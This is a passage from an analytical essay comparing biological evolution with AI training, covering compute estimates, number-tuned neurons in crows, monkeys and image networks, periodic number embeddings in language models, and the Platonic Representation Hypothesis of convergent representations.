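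Pope's title refers to a predicted jump in AI abilities, so sudden that alignment methods stop working. People who expect this jump often cite how fast humans progressed once their brains had evolved. Pope attributes that speed to culture. A brain that makes two small updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps and then discard the learner, so Pope doesn't expect AI to get a similar speedup from keeping learning that was previously lost. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data.

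One reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of this account misleading about evolutionary history. Pope assumes that everything animals learn is lost when their generation dies, but chimpanzees and even bumblebees can learn difficult techniques from one another. Culture may still explain the human jump, but the explanation has to account for why human culture kept growing when the culture of other animals did not.

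Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) also compares training with learning in one lifetime. Byrnes matches the genome to the code that programmers write, childhood learning to training, the adult to the trained network, and evolution to the engineers. He argues that automated search suits programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms need a lot of computation and depend on a few simple principles, so he expects people to keep designing them.

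This fits language models fairly well. People wrote gradient descent and chose the network's layout, and gradient descent then found the weights by search. But a new network starts with random weights, without the reflexes, drives and partly organised brain of a newborn animal, so training also has to do some of what evolution did for the animal. Byrnes himself allows that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is in a loose sense a learning algorithm discovered by search.

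The engineers' role complicates the question of convergence. If human intelligence replaced evolution in finding the learning algorithm, we can't infer from AI's success how easily a search without foresight would find one.

### What the two searches cost

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to replay the evolution of nervous systems. They started with 10¹⁹ insects, assumed each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals. The simulation would therefore have to cover a billion years of evolution, with 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Finishing it in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail it includes.

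A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. (The lower figure may be too low. The cheapest neuron model they describe takes about one operation per second, which would give 10³⁴ operations per second instead of 10³¹.)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies usually keep these figures secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

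Shulman and Bostrom's figures for a single neuron also give a rough cost for one human brain, with 10¹¹ neurons running for 20 years:

| Process | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain for 20 years, very simple neurons | 6 × 10²² |
| One human brain for 20 years, electrically realistic neurons | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Replaying neural evolution, low estimate | 3 × 10³⁸ |
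| Replaying neural evolution, high estimate | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Replaying evolution would take at least 600 billion times as much computing as training Grok 4. A frontier training run is much closer in computing to one lifetime of learning, which supports Pope and Byrnes. The match with a lifetime is loose, since more detailed neuron models would raise the brain's total by another factor of 1,000 to 10,000, though they would raise evolution's total too.

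Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need less computing than evolution did, because evolution isn't directed at intelligence, keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and gets stuck on designs that a person would notice and abandon. They couldn't say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Grok 4 took 12 to 25 orders of magnitude less computing than their estimates for evolution. That gap doesn't measure how much a more efficient version of evolution would save, because AI developers designed the learning algorithm themselves and trained the network on what people had already written.

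The training figure also leaves out the work that went into writing the text. A billion writers' brains, each running for 20 years at the lowest rate in the table, would perform 6 × 10³¹ operations, more than 100,000 times the total for Grok 4. Much of what those brains did never reached the page, so not all of these operations should be attributed to the text, but the total does show how much work by other minds the training figure can omit.

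### What the second search has reached

Language models can now carry out long technical tasks without help. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which the model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on the unrepaired versions.

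Models are weaker at retaining what they learn from their own work. A person who works through a hard problem learns from it and can build on the result years later. Byrnes contrasted this with GPT-3, which did not learn this way while answering a question. Most models in general use can write notes and reread them, but their weights still stay fixed between rounds of training.

A single trained network can write programs, answer medical questions and translate a poem. By the definition used for animals, such networks have a good deal of general intelligence. They developed it without a pallium, a body, a childhood or any need to survive, so none of these is necessary for this kind of generality.

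Trained language models show what a search other than biological evolution can do when it has a large body of writing by intelligent animals to learn from. In the formula for repeated evolution, P(T) = P(C) × P(T given C), let T be a general language model and C that body of writing. The models show that P(T given C) is high for competent engineers with enough computers. They provide no evidence about P(C), and because of selection effects, we would find ourselves on a planet where C was possible even if P(C) were small.

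### Inheritance through text

Language models have no human genes, but they learn from human explanations, arguments, solved problems and mistakes. If a model reasons about money or jealousy as people do, it may have learned this from us. The similarity would then be closer to descent than to convergence. In the same way, when bumblebees learned a two-step puzzle from trained bees, their success did not show that bees can invent the solution.

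Text transmits what human minds produce but not how brains are wired, which makes it an unusual kind of inheritance. A model may reach a human-sounding answer by a process very different from a person's, so similar answers are weak evidence of convergence. Similar internal mechanisms would be stronger evidence, unless the structure of the text would lead any system that learned to predict it to develop them.

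GLM 5.3 probably didn't copy finished attacks from its training data, because it had to work out how to attack particular flaws from fixes that had only just appeared. It could still have learned the general method from what people had written about similar attacks.

Shared errors are stronger evidence of inheritance than shared correct answers, because two systems can reach the same correct answer independently. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) summarises a companion study in which three language models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions from a prediction website. Their errors correlated at 0.77. The models' tendencies to guess too high or too low on particular topics also closely matched those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases and share one another's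 failures.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. A surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Suppose half the questions turn out "yes", and two programs give random probabilities, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If error means the forecast minus the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each program's forecasts is 1/12. The correlation between their errors is then

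(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75,

although neither program knows anything about the other or the questions. The match with older human biases is better evidence of inheritance, though people and models could also share a bias because some topics mislead anyone who relies on the same published information.

Models also resemble each other because developers train them on much of the same public text, build them from published designs, and sometimes train one on the output of another. Ten language models that agree are therefore a little like ten populations of sticklebacks that lost their armour through the same inherited gene. Both cases show that an outcome is repeatable from one starting point, but give little evidence about other starting points.

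### Designs that engineers invented repeatedly

People searching for better network designs have also arrived at the same features repeatedly. Spiro lists 14 that different research groups invented separately, each three to five times. They include attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, gating, which controls how much of a signal passes through, and normalisation, which keeps signals within a manageable range.

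AI researchers read each other's papers, so designs that recur in AI may be less independent than traits that evolve in separate biological lineages. Spiro acknowledges this and treats his counts of independent origins as upper bounds. Under his stricter counts, which require different fields of application and no shared authors, attention, normalisation and gating have four origins each.

Even the stricter counts are generous. For normalisation, three of the four "fields" are branches of computer vision, and for gating, three of the four are types of language network. If each group counts as one field, both features have only two origins. Inventions in language and vision could still be independent, but their inventors probably learned the same mathematics and used similar hardware. By the standards used for animals, this is closer to parallel evolution than to convergence.

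The list also includes only features that researchers invented at least three times. It doesn't count useful features that appeared once, so it can't show how often good designs recur. Spiro calculates that AI designs converge about 50,000 times as intensely as living things, but most of that difference comes from dividing by about 20 major research groups for AI and by millions of species for living things.

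Spiro argues more broadly that the set of possible designs matters more than the method of searching it. He collected 935 published experiments in which researchers removed or changed one part of a network. Removing a whole component made performance worse in 68 per cent of cases, made little difference in 19 per cent and improved it in 13 per cent. Harmful mutations also outnumber helpful ones in organisms. In the species he compares, 3 to 5 per cent of mutations are beneficial. He attributes the higher figure for AI to engineers testing changes they think might help.

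If Spiro is right, a search by engineers and a search by mutation should tend to find similar solutions, which would favour an attractor. But most machines that already work well get worse when someone removes a part. Spiro raises this objection himself, using an airliner as his example, and accepts that the match in the distributions alone could come from any system built of separate parts. He also had to reconstruct the data for most of the organisms from published summaries.

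The repeated inventions suggest that human engineers who face similar problems with similar tools often arrive at similar solutions. They don't show that a process without human intelligence would reach them, because every one of these searches relied on human intelligence.

### Separating shared constraints from inheritance

When a trained network resembles a human or animal mind, the cause could be a constraint that any successful learner faces, or something the network inherited. Suppose a language model and people both treat wolves as more like dogs than like sheep. Wolves and dogs really are alike, so any good learner might group them together. The model might also have read that they are alike. Three controls help to distinguish the explanations:

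| Control | What researchers would do | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Give the same inputs to a network with the same design and random weights | Whether the grouping comes from the design, the inputs or the way of measuring similarity |
| Altered data | Retrain the model without sentences that compare wolves and dogs, or with the two words swapped in some contexts | Whether the grouping depends on that feature of the text |
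| No human-made data | Train a network on an animal's surroundings, or let it learn by acting in a simulated world | Whether the grouping appears without human descriptions |

An untrained network is the easiest control to run. If it already shows most of the similarity, training can't be the reason. Retraining on altered data takes more work but can test a particular explanation, and researchers have used it to study how networks represent numbers. If the similarity remains after retraining, the explanation could still be right, because text is full of indirect clues. A model trained on text with no direct comparisons of wolves and dogs could still group them together because both words appear near "howl" and "pack".

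Training without human-made data is the most direct test of inheritance, but human influence is hard to remove. Photographs don't qualify, because people choose what to photograph and usually center it in the frame. Byrnes gives the example of a network that learns to play *Pac-Man* from screen pixels. Such a network can learn by trial and error without any text, but people designed the game and decided what earns points. A simulated world has the same problem unless its rules come from physics and its rewards are very simple.

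Researchers could also train networks of very different designs on the same data to measure how much of the similarity between models comes from shared engineering. None of these controls is enough alone. A similarity would be good evidence of a shared constraint if it is absent before training, survives changes to the data, and appears in networks of different designs trained without human-made data.

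A network that learned only from *Pac-Man* owes little to human writing, but it can't do much except play the game. The networks with the broadest abilities today learned from human writing, so they are not fully independent of human intelligence. A system that became as general without learning from human writing would be a much better candidate for another independent origin.

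## Number representations in animals and networks

Researchers can show the same picture of three dots to a monkey, a crow and an artificial network, then look in each for activity that depends on the number of dots. Number is therefore one of the few things whose representation (the pattern of activity that encodes it) they can compare directly across separately evolved brains and trained networks. Language models allow a further comparison because they learn about numbers from written text.

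### Neurons that prefer a number

*Evolution of cognitive and neural solutions enabling numerosity judgements* (Nieder, 2017) compares rhesus monkeys and carrion crows trained on nearly identical tasks in neurobiologist Andreas Nieder's laboratory at the University of Tübingen. An animal sees a picture with, say, three dots. The dots disappear for a second, then another picture appears. If it also has three dots, the monkey earns a reward by releasing a lever, and the crow by pecking the screen. If the number is different, the animal must not respond. Dot size and position vary from picture to picture. In some control pictures, the total area of the dots stays the same whatever their number, so the animal can't judge by how much of the screen they cover.

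Ditz and Nieder (2015), in *Neurons selective to the number of visual items*, recorded neurons in two crows as they did this task with one to five dots. The neurons were in the part of the nidopallium that works like a mammal's prefrontal cortex. Of 499 neurons, 98 changed their firing with the number of dots but not with the type of picture. Each of these fired most for a particular number. A neuron that fired most for three dots fired less for two or four, and less again for one or five. In monkeys, 20 to 30 per cent of neurons in two areas of the cortex behave this way.

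In both species, neurons that prefer larger numbers have wider tuning, meaning that they also respond to more of the neighbouring numbers. The animals' mistakes follow the same pattern. If an animal can just tell four dots from six, it can just tell eight from twelve, because what matters is the ratio. A logarithmic scale turns equal ratios into equal distances:

log 6 − log 4 = log 12 − log 8.

On such a scale the tuning curves have roughly the same width for every preferred number, and they become more symmetrical.

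The crow neurons show that the scale is compressed, but are only weak evidence that it is logarithmic. Ditz and Nieder fitted symmetrical curves to the neurons' responses on several scales. The average fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 on an ordinary scale and 0.78 on both a logarithmic and a cube-root scale. The crows' choices were clearer evidence for a logarithmic scale.

When a crow made a mistake, neurons fired at 71 per cent of their usual rate for their preferred number. Monkey neurons also respond more weakly when the animal makes a mistake. This suggests that the animals use these neurons to do the task, although lapses of attention could separately weaken the neurons' responses and cause the mistakes.

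Neurons can be tuned to number without training on number. Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues (2018), in *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity*, trained two crows to match the colour of dots and ignore how many there were. The birds performed at chance when all the dots were black, so they had not learned to match number. Even so, 48 of 403 neurons (12 per cent) were tuned to number. Viswanathan and Nieder (2013) had earlier found 13 and 14 per cent in two brain areas of untrained monkeys. Wagener and colleagues lean towards an inborn ability, but they accept that adult crows could have acquired the tuning through a lifetime of looking at things.

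### How far the match between brains goes

Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and Nieder gives an example from hearing. Birds and mammals both locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, but their brainstems make the comparison in fundamentally different ways. Recording from neurons therefore tested whether crows and monkeys handle number alike, and could have shown that they do not.

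They had preferred numbers, tuning that widened as those numbers grew, and weaker responses on trials with errors. Some monkey neurons also respond most to a particular number, such as three, whether the items are dots or sounds. Nobody had tested crows for this when Nieder wrote the review. Monkeys also have a different kind of number neuron. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons whose responses steadily rose or fell as the number of items increased from 2 to 32, without a preferred number in between. They suggested that these neurons provide input to the ones tuned to particular numbers.

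The precision of monkeys and crows matches less well than it first appears, because the crows' precision varied with the task. The Weber fraction is the smallest difference an animal can reliably detect, divided by the number it starts from. It was between 0.47 and 0.60 in monkeys, and 0.47 and 0.51 in the two crows. But when the same crows had to tell apart widely spaced numbers up to 30, their Weber fractions rose to 1.12 and 1.51, presumably because this task didn't require them to be precise.

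Nieder regards the shared code as convergent because the brain areas involved evolved separately. Ditz and Nieder also mention that birds and mammals may have inherited the basic circuit, which would make the code an example of parallel evolution.

Bees would be a more independent comparison. Nieder cites experiments in which honeybees generalised from one visual pattern to others by number, and in which insects used number to navigate. These experiments suggest that a brain with about a million neurons can extract number, but they don't show how. In 2018 Wagener and colleagues knew of single-neuron recordings on number only from macaques and crows. Wu, Peng and colleagues have since recorded from pigeons (*Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, 2026), but pigeons share most of their brain design with crows. Finding neurons tuned to number in a bee would be much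 stronger evidence that the code is an attractor.

### Number units in image networks

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) reported the same tuning in an artificial network. They trained the network to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, such as spiders and necklaces, a task unrelated to number. They then showed it 336 pictures, each with between 1 and 30 dots.

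Of the 37,632 units in the last layer before classification, 3,601 were tuned to number. Their tuning was broader for larger numbers and fitted compressed scales better than a linear one. The team also trained a small network to judge from these units alone whether two pictures had the same number of dots. This network was right 81 per cent of the time, and the units responded more weakly to their preferred numbers when it was wrong.

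| | Monkeys | Crows | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share tuned to number without training on number | 13 to 14% | 12% | 9.6% |
| Tuning widens for larger numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response to preferred number on mistaken trials | Weaker | 71% of normal | 91% of normal |

Researchers soon found number-tuned units in untrained networks too, which undermined the obvious interpretation that learning to recognise objects had produced a sense of number as a by-product. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the trained weights within each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network. Shuffling destroys whatever the arrangement of the weights had encoded, but number-tuned units still appeared. The shuffled network kept the trained network's mix of large and small weights, but the same group then found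 tuned units in a network whose weights had been random from the start (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021, *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*).

They traced the tuning to combinations of simpler units, some responding more as the number of dots rises and others responding less. Suppose, for example, that one unit responds to one, two, three, four and five dots with strengths of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and another with strengths of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. A unit that adds them together responds with 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4, so it responds most to three dots. Among thousands of random connections, some will happen to combine units in this way.

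Object recognition is therefore not necessary for number tuning in these networks, and the 9.6 per cent is not evidence that the network learned anything about number. Nasr and Nieder accepted in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) that such units also appear without training. Learning may still matter for harder images. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet on photographs, where a network has to separate objects from their background to judge how many there are. Groups of units encoded number differently in the two versions, which suggests that judging number in photographs depends on experience.

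Researchers also disagree about which units matter. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, a review of animal and network studies, describes a network trained to reconstruct 51,200 simple images instead of classifying them. The responses of its number units changed steadily as the number increased, with no peak at a preferred number. The review takes this as a sign that units tuned to particular numbers may not be needed.

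If random wiring is enough to produce tuning to number, number neurons are probably easy for a layered visual system to acquire. That makes them a good candidate for an attractor, but it also means that a crow and a monkey could both have them without sharing anything that makes the two animals clever.

### Repeating patterns in language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models that give every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. For each token, the model learns a list of 1,024 values called an embedding. The token for 47 doesn't show that the number ends in 7, so the model can learn this only from how people use the number.

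Fu and colleagues put the embeddings in numerical order and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. If e(n) is the embedding of the number n, and there are N numbers, the pattern at period T is

F = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × exp(−2πi n/T),

and its power is the squared length of F. Power was unusually high at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek-V3, which use the Transformer design, several models with other designs, and older systems that learn only which words occur together.

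Fu and colleagues found the same peaks without using a model, by counting how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than nearby numbers, so the counts rise and fall every five or ten numbers.

To find out whether the embeddings contained anything more useful, the team fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of an embedding's values. The probe had to predict the remainder when the number is divided by T. At period 10 the remainder is just the last digit. Cohen's kappa, the agreement score they used, corrects for guessing:

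κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

Multiplied by 100, it is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect prediction. A score of 85 at period 10 means that the probe gets about 87 per cent of last digits right. Fu and colleagues trained most of the systems below on the same 10 billion tokens of text:

| System | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 78 |
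| word2vec, an older word-embedding method | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | Chance |
| Counts of each number in the text | Chance |

The gap between the Transformer and the LSTM is partly due to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The Transformer scored 85 when trained with Muon, but the LSTM was trained with AdamW. The Transformer scored 72 with AdamW, which is a fairer comparison and still far above chance. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer did.

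### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. It concerns numbers grouped by their remainder after division by a period T. At T = 10, for example, one group contains 7, 17, 27 and so on. The total power at period T and its harmonics (the shorter periods that fit into T a whole number of times) equals N times the variance between the groups' average embeddings.

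Logistic regression, the type of probe the team used, can do better than chance only if the power is above zero, because at zero power all the groups have the same average. The theorem is slightly too strong, because it rules out success by any linear classifier. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 have one-value embeddings of −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a cut at zero still sorts four of the six numbers correctly.

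Power is not sufficient, because the averages can be far apart while the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues show this with embeddings that have a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (number of complete tens in n).

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and about 38, and numbers ending in 8 start at 40, so nine cuts separate all ten groups perfectly. If B is 31 instead, 7 stays at 35, but 17 moves to 66 and 997 to 3,104. Every group is then spread along the whole line and mixed with the others, so a linear classifier does little better than guessing. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because the group averages are still 5 apart.

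What matters is how far apart the averages are compared with the spread inside each group:

separation = variance between group averages / variance within groups.

A probe can use any direction in the embedding where this ratio is high. In the LSTM, the repeating pattern lay mostly in directions where numbers with the same last digit also varied widely. The LSTM's highest ratio was about a hundredth of the Transformer's.

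When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, the LSTM's score rose from chance to 39 at period 10 and to 85 at period 2, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the original LSTM's failure. Its chance score shows only that a linear probe couldn't find information about last digits in the embeddings, not that the network had none.

### What changing the data showed

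Fu and colleagues then kept the Transformer and Muon fixed and changed what the model could learn from:

| Change to training | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77 |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72 |
| No number can influence another | 45 |
| The model sees two tokens at a time | 41 |
| Numbers swapped for runs of numbers from other documents | 29 |
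| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | Chance |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, even the last, which left only the frequencies intact, so the frequencies alone are enough to produce the peaks. Readable last digits require more than the frequencies, and the model seems to get them from several sources. Swapping the numbers lowered the score more than isolating them from one another did, so the words around a number were an important clue. Isolation also lowered the score considerably, so the model was learning from other numbers too.

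The difference also seems to affect what a model can do. When the team trained two of these models further on addition, the one originally trained on unaltered data learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. This doesn't show that readable last digits caused the faster learning, since random numbers would also have prevented the model from learning other things about quantities.

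In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on sums alone, without ordinary language. The numbers had up to nine digits, which the models processed in blocks of three. To get each block of the answer right, a model has to add two blocks, include any carry and discard multiples of 1,000. This task requires remainders, and the probes became nearly perfect at periods 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. When every number in the sum fitted in one token, the model no longer had to work with remainders. The embeddings then varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

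The periods came from human notation. Models trained on sums in base 15 developed readable remainders at periods 3, 5 and 15 instead. Models trained in base 16 developed none, and Fu and colleagues think this is because 16 can't be split into two smaller factors with no common divisor. That explanation is plausible, but they tested only one base of this kind.

Larger models may learn number representations that are less closely tied to notation. A number's last digit doesn't determine its remainder after division by 7, and most of the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed scored near chance on these remainders. DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the eight, scored 84.

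### Matching signatures and matching mechanisms

A signature is a pattern researchers can measure from outside, such as a peak at period 10 or a tuning curve that widens. A mechanism is the process that produces the signature and how the system uses it. The LSTM, the Transformer and a plain count of numbers share a signature because they share the statistics of the same body of text, even though the count has no mechanism for representing numbers.

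Fu and colleagues call both the peaks and the readable remainders convergent evolution, and compare them with the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods. The comparison fits the peaks poorly, because both kinds of eye form images, while a peak may have no function in the model. Readable remainders are a better candidate for convergence, because models acquired them both from ordinary text and from long sums. But the models all started from the same human number system, so this is closer to parallel evolution.

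Trained and untrained image networks may also arrive at the same number tuning by different mechanisms, if two results are both right. Kim and colleagues traced the tuned units in untrained networks to units whose responses increase or decrease as numbers rise. But when Nasr and colleagues removed such units from their trained network, the tuned units hardly changed, and accuracy on the matching task fell only from 81 to 77 per cent.

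This makes the similarity between crows and monkeys harder to interpret. Both species saw much the same pictures, and going from one dot to two changes a picture far more than going from 20 to 21. Many noisy visual systems might therefore have wider tuning for larger numbers, however they were built. In both species, number neurons responded more weakly on trials the animal got wrong. This is better evidence that the two brains use these neurons similarly, but the image network's units showed a smaller version of the same effect.

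An experiment that interferes with the neurons would be more informative. If silencing the neurons that respond most strongly to three made both crows and monkeys misjudge three dots but not one or five, the two species would have more in common than the shape of their tuning curves.

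## Shared representations across models and brains

Researchers could look for number neurons in crows because they knew what such neurons might respond to. They have no such starting point for most of what a brain or network has learned, and the units of two systems don't correspond. The fortieth unit of an image network has no particular counterpart in a language model, which may not even have the same number of units. Researchers therefore give both systems the same items and compare which items produce similar responses within each system. For example, the two systems match in this respect if each responds to wolves much as it responds to dogs, and quite differently to buses. Representational alignment is the degree to which the two patterns of similarity match.

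### Comparing neighbours and distances

A system responds to each item with a list of activity values, and two items are similar for that system if their lists are similar. The mutual nearest-neighbour score takes each item in turn, finds the k items most similar to it in each system, and works out what share of them the two systems have in common. The final score is the average over all items. Suppose an image model and a language model process four animals, with k = 2:

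| Animal | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf, sheep | Cat, wolf | 1/2 |
| Wolf | Dog, sheep | Sheep, dog | 2/2 |
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, sheep | 1/2 |
| Sheep | Dog, wolf | Wolf, dog | 2/2 |

The score is 0.75, only slightly above the 0.67 that two unrelated models would average here. This chance score is k/(n − 1) for n items. With 1,024 items and k = 10, it is only about 0.01, so a low score can still be well above chance.

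This score depends only on which items are neighbours, whereas centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar the items are. CKA lists the similarity of every pair of items in each system and adjusts for the averages. It then measures whether the pairs that are unusually similar in one system are also unusually similar in the other, and in the same proportions. A score of 1 means that the adjusted lists match apart from scale. Two models can agree on every item's neighbours and still score below 1, for example if one represents wolves and dogs as nearly identical and the other represents them as much less alike.

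### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and a good enough learner could recover the same structure from either. If the hypothesis is right, the shared representation is an attractor, a state that learning tends to reach from many starting points.

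Part of the evidence came from comparing how 78 image models, which differed in design, training data and training task, responded to 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 separate tests had representations more similar to one another than weak models did.

The more surprising evidence came from comparing image models with language models trained only on text. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the image models and their captions to the language models, then took the highest neighbour score from any pair of layers. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. They found only a very weak trend with CKA, which they thought too strict for their purpose because it also counts how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

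Models that learn which words occur together in text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them. The team found a similar arrangement by measuring which colours occur together in photographs.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' representations converge. Few representations work for many tasks at once, so models trained on more tasks should end up more alike. Larger models are also more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists, while small models reach different approximations of it. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions that fit the data, which would keep large models from diverging despite their extra capacity. The argument about tasks resembles Conway Morris's view that constraints leave evolution with few workable solutions.

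They also show how convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some models learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity such a model gives to observations a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If a dog appears in 10 per cent of scenes and a lead in 4 per cent, chance predicts that both will appear in 0.4 per cent. If both in fact appear in 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.004 = 5, so they occur together five times as often as chance predicts. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so both kinds of model learn the same similarities.

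Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. A caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that models can't fully converge if they have different information, and found that more detailed captions gave higher scores. They also acknowledge that AI researchers may favour human-like systems, and that designs suited to current hardware spread whether or not they are best. Both would make models alike for reasons largely unrelated to the structure of reality.

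### Why a general agent needs a model of its world

A mathematical result gives another reason to expect common structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

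The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent always sees the full state. It receives goals with up to n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

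The method is to offer the agent choices and infer its expectations from what it chooses. For example, a robot might repeatedly push a door that opens with some fixed probability each time. It can aim for the door to open at most three times in ten pushes, or more than three times. A perfect agent will choose the more likely goal. If it prefers "more than three" to "at most three", but "at most four" to "more than four", the door must open with a probability between about 0.36 and 0.45. An observer can therefore estimate the probability from the robot's choices, without looking inside it.

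Longer goals allow finer estimates. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit falls from 0.25 with ten steps to 0.07 with a hundred. Rare events are an exception, because an agent can do well on most goals while being badly wrong about something that almost never happens. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

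They tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain how planning and imagination arose in nature without a special cause such as a complex social life. An animal that could die if it didn't solve a navigation problem on the first try would need a world model, which could then support other abilities. This would fit octopuses, which mostly live alone. The theorem shows what a capable agent must contain, but it doesn't show how likely evolution is to produce one.

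Animals also never see the full state of their environment. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, extends the result to agents with partial information, provided the situation can be reset and repeated. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers partial information and extends the result to agents that act partly at random.

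The theorem supports the Platonic hypothesis only indirectly. It gives reason to expect that capable agents in the same environment will have information in common, but not that they will store it in the same format. Two agents that have learned the same probabilities could store them in completely different ways, so they need not agree on which items are neighbours. Agents with different bodies also have different actions available, and therefore different things to predict.

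### Correcting for size and sample

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can appear to converge when they haven't, because they are usually wider and deeper. With a limited number of items, wide layers get a positive CKA score even when the data are unrelated, and the score grows with width. Deeper models have more layers to compare, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

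To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if that is negative. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

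Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models from the original comparison. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because it is about relations between things. It is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall arrangement would also agree on neighbours.

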